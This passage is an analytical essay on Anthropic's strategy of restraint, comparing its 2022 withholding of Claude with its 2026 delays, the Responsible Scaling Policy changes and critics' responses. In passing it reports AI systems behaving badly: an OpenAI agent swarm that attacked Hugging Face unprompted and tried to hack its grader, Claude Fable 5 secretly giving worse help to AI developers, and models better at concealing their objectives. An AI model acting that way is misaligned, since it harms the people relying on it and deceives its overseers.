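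Citing the pitch deck, one participant argued that Amodei could not honestly have told investors he hoped for an unassailable lead while telling Moskovitz he would avoid a meaningful one. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can be far ahead in what it has built without selling its best model. Gwern imagined two leading developers that each kept improvements in reserve. Newcomers would have little reason to spend $10 billion on a competing model if the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing something better. Anthropic could then have been impossible for newcomers to catch while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind it.

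The first participant found it hard to believe that investors would provide billions of dollars to a company that planned never to sell a product substantially better than its main competitor's. Gwern replied by describing a start-up that had raised tens of billions after telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The example, a reference to OpenAI, shows that investors will sometimes accept strange terms, but not that Anthropic told its own investors about any such terms.

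Whether Claude 3 broke a rule depends on which version of the rule is meant.

| Possible rule | Where it comes from | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not publish capabilities research | Anthropic's 2023 essay | No |
| Do not stir up excitement about the latest advances | Amodei's 2022 podcast interview | Yes, judging by the announcement |
| Do not meaningfully advance the frontier | Moskovitz's recollection | Doubtful, since GPT-4 Turbo was about as good |
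| Release only second-best models | Gwern's recollection | Yes by Anthropic's own claims, no by most comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo |

The last two rows put Anthropic in an awkward position. As one critic pointed out, the company had either pushed the frontier or exaggerated how good its model was.

### From holding back to meeting safeguards

By the time Claude 3 came out, Anthropic had published a policy on a different kind of restraint. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic had said it planned to commit, in a way outsiders could check, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. This plan led to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 19 September 2023.

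The early versions defined levels of capability and the protections required at each. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger measures to stop people misusing or stealing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes these protections as the ones needed to keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if its protections fell short.

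The RSP and the reasoning of 2022 can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

| Model | Reasoning of 2022 | Early RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Far ahead of anything public, with the required safeguards | Hold it back, because a release could start a race | Release it |
| No better than rivals' public models, without the required safeguards | Fear of a race gives no reason to wait | Hold it back |

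Hubinger said in March 2024 that, under the new strategy, Anthropic would promise safeguards strong enough to keep its models from making a catastrophe more likely, and would train and release models only as those promises allowed. Another participant concluded that the company would not move faster than it could improve its safety procedures, but was otherwise content to push the frontier.

Critics objected that Anthropic had not announced this as a change. One critic, who believed Anthropic had promised to stay at or behind the frontier, read the RSP in 2023 and found nothing that contradicted this, since a policy on how to scale safely is compatible with scaling slowly. To change strategy openly, Anthropic would have had to describe the old approach, the new one and its reasons for switching.

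Under the new approach, outsiders can compare a company's published safeguards with what it does, whereas in 2022 nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether it was holding back its best model. The approach also gives a company that is already ahead a reason to stop. But it does little about the danger that worried Amodei in 2022. Even if Anthropic tests a model thoroughly, launching it can lead a competitor to rush out its own.

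In one respect, the early RSP was stricter than Anthropic's reasoning in 2022. The company held Claude back only until someone else released a chatbot. Under the RSP's pause commitment, it would have had to stop even while its rivals continued, and accept falling behind until its safeguards were ready.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update to the policy so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summarises the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

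The layout of the new policy reflects the change, as it begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviews. Anthropic has revised it several times since, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the appendix.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views, an employee added that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic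 was binding itself irrevocably.

Some readers thought this impression was reasonable. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier explanation of such policies, which said that developers would delay deployment or development "if needed" to get protections in place. The commenter accepted that this did not explicitly promise a pause by one company alone, but thought it would be odd to read it as having an unstated exception for when other companies were not delaying. Elsewhere, the explanation did discuss the possibility that responsible developers would keep such commitments while others ignored them.

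This resembles the dispute over Claude 3. In both cases, many of Anthropic's supporters believed that it would accept a disadvantage whatever its competitors did, and Anthropic or its staff replied that the company had never promised quite that much. The reply is stronger for the RSP, because the warning about competitors was in the published text. Even so, if a company may withdraw a promise when its rivals do not follow, the promise is poor evidence that the company will give up an advantage alone.

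Version 3.0 also brings Anthropic closer to what it did in 2022, when it waited until a rival moved. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT removed the main reason for holding Claude back, which was to avoid starting a race. But the comparison is not entirely in Anthropic's favour, because a rival's release of a dangerous model does not make a second one harmless. If each model had an independent 1 per cent chance of enabling a disaster in a given year, the risk would be 1 per cent with one on the market and 1.99 per cent with both.

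A second model adds less risk if the same people would misuse either one. A criminal who can already get instructions from a rival's model gains little from Claude. Anthropic's move to the frontier is therefore easier to defend when the danger is misuse than when it comes from the model itself, such as an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes, because each additional model could also act that way.

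### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's defence of its position begins with research. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic gave four reasons why safety work needs large models:

- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how those methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only tests on large models can prove it.

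Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that when someone keeps asking a question a small model can't answer correctly, it may respond incoherently, while a larger model may repeat a plausible false answer and give reasons for it. Researchers who studied only small models would have missed this problem.

Dario Amodei's example on the Dwarkesh Podcast was debate, a safety method in which two models argue and a human judges between them. He and his colleagues had written about it at OpenAI in 2018, but the models they tried it on could not argue coherently enough for it to work well. He thought inventing such methods was the easy part and that researchers learned far more by trying them on strong models. Even interpretability, which had made a lot of progress without frontier models, was starting to benefit from them, because researchers could use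 a powerful model to help explain a weaker one. He described safety and scaling as intertwined, like two coiled snakes.

Amodei agreed that the leading models of 2023 had cost roughly $100 million each, and his interviewer expected training runs costing $10 billion within two or three years. Amodei said Anthropic could study weaker models if the frontier became too expensive, but he doubted it would learn enough from them. The alternative was to find the money and accept the trade-offs. He also hoped that danger might lead companies or governments to slow down together, which would spare Anthropic the choice.

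He thought the trade-offs were better than they looked because of the race to the top. Part of Anthropic's plan was "paradoxically to make other organizations more like us". Anthropic had used its interpretability research to attract recruits, and other companies eventually started doing such research too. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that rivals had followed Anthropic's lead within months.

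A company with strong models can also give governments evidence. Before Dario Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023, Anthropic spent about six months working with experts on how biological attacks happen. They found that its models usually could not supply the key steps missing from textbooks and web searches, but sometimes could. Amodei concluded from the trend across models that there would be a serious problem within two or three years. Daniela Amodei had argued in 2022 that AI needed standards like those for financial companies. Dario thought laws worked best when they formalised practices companies had already tried.

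This is a serious case for working close to the frontier, but a weaker one for releasing the best model first. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers developed constitutional AI while the company was studying a chatbot it was not selling. The biological research also took place while GPT-4 was stronger than any Claude model. Amodei's March 2022 standard, "reasonably close to state of the art", seems to have been good enough for both. He also said then that academics could do some safety research without large models.

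The argument about money better explains what changed. With about $700 million from investors, Anthropic could afford to keep a model to itself in 2022, but a company that needs billions of dollars for its next model has to sell the current one. It might not have to sell the best model available, since Gwern's policy would have allowed Anthropic to earn money from second-best models. But customers can switch easily, and another participant in the March 2024 discussion argued that a better-trained model wins at every price. Staying second might therefore have become too expensive even for a company that wanted to.

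The greatest difficulty is a leading company's influence on its rivals. Anthropic held Claude back because it believed competitors would respond to an impressive launch by hurrying. The race to the top depends on competitors responding to good safety practices by copying them. They can do both, but a company that leads in products as well as safety research encourages both responses at once. A competitor that has a model ready, as OpenAI did in November 2022, can copy a launch within weeks, but it may gain no customers by copying a safety practice.

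A company can also set an example without having the best model. Before it had any products, Anthropic published about 15 hours of videos and some software tools to help other researchers take up its approach to interpretability. But other companies have to be able to see the example. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that good security spreads less easily between companies than good research, because companies have to do much of it quietly. Anthropic also held Claude back quietly in 2022, so that example could spread less easily too.

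In the same interview, Amodei said of being at the frontier, "The costs are not zero," and accepted that Anthropic was bidding up the price of chips and talent. His main defence was that others had done more to speed up AI. He thought Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times as much as anything else. That was a reasonable point in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company with a weaker model than OpenAI's, but it became much less persuasive once Anthropic was one of the companies setting the pace.

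Anthropic's 2022 reasoning also implies that restraint matters most when it comes from the leading company. A company in second place cannot postpone the next big advance by waiting, because the leader will release it anyway. Anthropic could postpone one in 2022 only because it had a better model than the public had seen. In Zarkesh's account of its strategy, Anthropic is again able to postpone an advance, but finds this harder to justify now that staff have come to see keeping the lead as a good in itself.

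## The delays of 2026 compared with 2022

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, and in November it postponed training its next model. Between these two decisions, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic reportedly considered a launch to win back ground from OpenAI. By then Anthropic was one of the leaders of the AI race, which it had hoped to delay in 2022 by not releasing Claude.

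### Mythos

Amodei wrote in an October post, reported by Constantin, that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. The company worried about their hacking ability. It said that in its own tests Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model could write code to exploit such flaws.

As in 2022, news of the model spread early, when drafts of Anthropic's announcement leaked on 26 March. The company announced the model on 7 April and said it had no plans for a general release. Instead it gave early access to more than forty companies, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers learned to exploit them. The programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to about 200 organisations by early June. A few uninvited people also gained access on the first day, reportedly using details from another company's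 data breach.

On 9 June, after a delay of its own choosing, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Programs called classifiers check each request, and a weaker Claude model answers any they flag as touching on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone until 1 July, a delay it did not choose.

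That wait, usually given as four months, lasted between 14 and 18 weeks, depending on when in February the model was ready. Anthropic would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. Amodei thought the wait had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He may be right, but the company's business did not visibly suffer. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale.

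Unlike in 2022, people outside Anthropic could make use of these months. By May, the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as serious, but in September the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws found. Some people doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. In one independent test of eight openly available models, all of them identified a flaw that Anthropic had publicised as a discovery by Mythos.

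Announcing Mythos risked provoking competitors, a risk Anthropic had avoided in 2022 by staying silent. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it wanted to be careful about this kind of public demonstration. The French company Mistral began developing its own model after European banks failed to get access, and by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Chinese developers would probably have pursued that ability anyway. But if Anthropic's main concern had still been to avoid provoking competitors, it would have had good reason to say less.

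Anthropic may also have limited access because it lacked the chips to serve everyone, as it probably did in 2022. Industry estimates put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters, more than 45 times as many as GPT-3, and a model that large is expensive to run. This is conjecture, and the danger of hacking is enough to explain the limits without it.

### The call for an industry-wide slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for writing then. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program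 that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
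3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted the other two to happen only jointly.

He also explained why he had not called for a slowdown earlier. When people proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He said models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared using them to study alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. In his view, an extra year or two would now be enough to greatly reduce the danger.

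This argument is hard to reconcile with Amodei's defence of the 2022 decision. If models were too weak in 2023 for extra time to help much, the few months that he says the world gained in 2022 cannot have helped alignment research much either. The two views are compatible if the purpose in 2022 was to keep companies from falling into bad habits, since a race can be harmful before the models themselves are. But Anthropic originally explained in 2023 that it had kept Claude for safety research, and Amodei's later argument makes that research look less valuable.

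The essay's view of acting alone is easier to reconcile with the 2022 decision. Nobody had started the race when Anthropic held Claude back, so one company could delay the start. By 2026 several companies were level or nearly level. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider discussion that was missing.

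A company can hold this position without ever slowing down. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a pledge to slow down only if every rival verifiably does the same "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which suggests that agreement was not hopeless, although praising a proposal did not commit them to following it.

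Anthropic also stood to benefit from an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A limit that applied equally to all companies would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think AI companies should regulate themselves.

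### The reported answer to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It soon accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8 per cent for Claude Fable. Customers of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

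A week after Amodei's essay, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its share sale. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The company declined to comment. Some investors wondered whether Anthropic would remain the leading supplier to businesses, while others thought its lead was too large for Astra to threaten.

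Anthropic did release more models that autumn. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) mentions that the company published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but does not give the day. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, nine days before Anthropic priced its shares. Reuters did not name the model planned as the answer to Astra. It could have been either of these, though Opus 5.5 may already have been out when the Reuters story appeared.

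These releases make it hard to see any slowdown at Anthropic in the weeks after Amodei called for one. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group had concluded the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. The releases did not break any promise in Amodei's essay, which had ruled out "halting model training or technical progress". They also fit the reasoning of 2022, when Anthropic waited only until a competitor had launched.

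### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

In October, a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Many supporters of regulation objected because it would have overridden parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the company's response missed the point. On 19 October he published a list of nine things that he thought made it hard to tell what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered at length two days later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides.

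| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip design team, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and has Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and began before his call for a slowdown |
| It dropped its commitment to pause alone, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models internally | The company needed the flexibility |
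| It told Congress that hacking by Claude was best explained by a misconfiguration, remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | It could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei then gave nine examples of his own from the past year. He said all of them had hurt Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. One was the delay of Mythos. Anthropic had also supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and installed biological safeguards so strict that, Amodei said, biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. It had turned away companies under Chinese control and backed limits on exports to China. It had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that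 President Trump responded to this refusal by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The other examples were an essay on policy, detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive and does not think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. Sceptics raise the same problem about 2022, when a shortage of servers could have led Anthropic to the same decision as concern about a race.

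Calvin's list is largely about how fast Anthropic is moving and how few constraints it has, while Amodei's is about how much money it has given up. A company can refuse customers, pay for strict safeguards and still speed up the whole field. Of Amodei's nine examples, only the Mythos delay clearly involved holding back a frontier model, so it is the closest to the 2022 decision.

He did not want to give up the lead that makes such sacrifices possible. According to Constantin, he said that the race to the top works only if the company using it is at the frontier. But the following month he wrote that the strategy also works to some extent for other companies, though less powerfully.

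### Slowing down in the share prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Form S-1, on 26 October, five days after Amodei's reply. Mowshowitz read it as saying that the company would pace the frontier only together with its rivals, which matches the September essay. He also found that the business plan depended on recursive self-improvement, which is harder to reconcile with that essay. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

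Anthropic did tell investors about the dangers. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure. It also said the models increasingly carried out its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. These are strong reasons to slow down, but disclosing them to investors does not oblige Anthropic to do so.

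The prospectus also says that Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot easily vote out the people who decide to postpone a model. Anthropic could also afford to wait, as Mowshowitz estimates it had about $131 billion on hand. But it had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if its revenue keeps growing.

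### The November delay

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus had suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several steps the company was taking without waiting for its competitors. The most striking was to delay pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

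Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before starting pretraining (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

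Constantin lists other measures from the essay:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff, including some senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve later ones.

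The 14-day wait slightly slows recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to design the next, keeping a new one out of research for two weeks lengthens every round. Two weeks adds about 8 per cent to a six-month round but nearly a quarter to a two-month round, so the rule matters more as progress speeds up. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

He asked Congress to turn the ideas behind these steps into law by requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators, limiting how fast AI can improve AI, and setting rules for the pace of frontier development. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the main objection to the strategy Anthropic has followed since Claude 3.

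### How the three delays compare

| | First Claude, 2022 | Mythos, 2026 | Next model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Safety research and fear of starting a race | Misuse by hackers | Security of the weights and alignment |
| Announced at the time? | No | Yes, after a leak | Yes, once it was under way |
| Who had access | Staff and paid testers | Staff, then selected organisations | Nobody, as training had not begun |
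| Position against rivals | Possibly ahead in conversation, with no product on sale | Several months ahead, by Amodei's estimate | Among the leaders, with rivals close behind |
| Length | Three to seven months until ChatGPT | About four months | At least six weeks |
| What ended it | A competitor's launch | Stronger safeguards against hacking | Planned to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

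The first Claude was the only model Anthropic held back until a competitor launched. Anthropic tied the end of the Mythos delay to its safeguards and has done the same for the November delay, so in principle a rival's launch should not shorten either one. This is stricter than Anthropic's restraint in 2022 and close to what its early Responsible Scaling Policy required. But the company is no longer committed to pausing if its competitors don't, so it can set the standard for release, judge whether it has met that standard, and change its mind.

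Postponing training also differs from postponing a release. Anthropic kept improving Claude in 2022 while withholding it from the public, so the overhang could grow, and partners and staff could use Mythos before June. A model that has not been trained cannot leak, be used for research or suddenly appear on the market. The November delay is therefore the most direct attempt of the three to slow the growth of capabilities, though a company can recover some of the time by preparing a better training run while it waits.

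Rivals also knew about the delays of 2026, whereas Anthropic had kept quiet in 2022. In November 2026 the company told competitors what it was doing and for how long, which gave them a chance to do the same, but they could equally have used the time to catch up. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

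### Doubts about the newer delays

Some critics wondered whether the November delay was real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Fable 5.2 had come out on 9 November, so a gap before the next big training run would not be surprising. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using a public statement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. The evaluators now working at the company could also find out. Neither safeguard is certain to work, but in 2022 Anthropic made no announcement that anyone could check.

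The measures may also serve Anthropic's own interests. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, which protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. Wright describes a more awkward case. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model secretly gave worse help to people developing AI systems, in order to slow recursive self-improvement. After users accused the company of sabotaging competitors, it apologised and made the refusals visible. In late November some users complained that Claude was again quietly interfering with their work, though it was unclear whether the documented safeguards were involved. A safeguard that hinders rivals works poorly as a costly signal, because a company that cared only about profit might adopt it too.

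Others accept that the delay was real but think it far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But he believes that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei himself estimated in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

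The critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can still control and only then spend its lead on safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. If so, Anthropic could not delay for six weeks without losing its lead, just when a delay would matter most. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei's appeals to Congress and to other companies are attempts to do that, but So8res thinks Anthropic undermines them by describing the danger less plainly than its leaders' beliefs require.

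Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defended short delays with a rough calculation. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic leads, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. If six weeks of safety work raised its 80 per cent to 82, the delay would be worth it only if the chance of losing the lead were below about 9 per cent. Someone who accepts these figures would wait for weeks but not for years. This reason for keeping the delay short doesn't apply if Anthropic is no safer than its rivals.

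Supporters can also argue that Anthropic had more money at stake in 2026. In the summer of 2022 it had nothing on sale, and its largest potential gain was speculative. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If the November delay eventually cost it a tenth of that, it would lose about $770 million, more than it had raised in total by the time it held back the first Claude. A 1 per cent fall in its market value would cost shareholders $15 billion. Anthropic also had far fewer investors to answer to in 2022.

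Relative to the company's size, however, the 2026 sacrifice looks smaller. The $770 million loss was about 0.6 per cent of the cash Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. On the middle estimate of what a launch in 2022 might have earned, holding Claude back cost Anthropic more than three quarters of the money it had raised. Although Anthropic risked more money in 2026, the 2022 decision may have put more of the company's future at risk, if its founders understood at the time what a chatbot could be worth.
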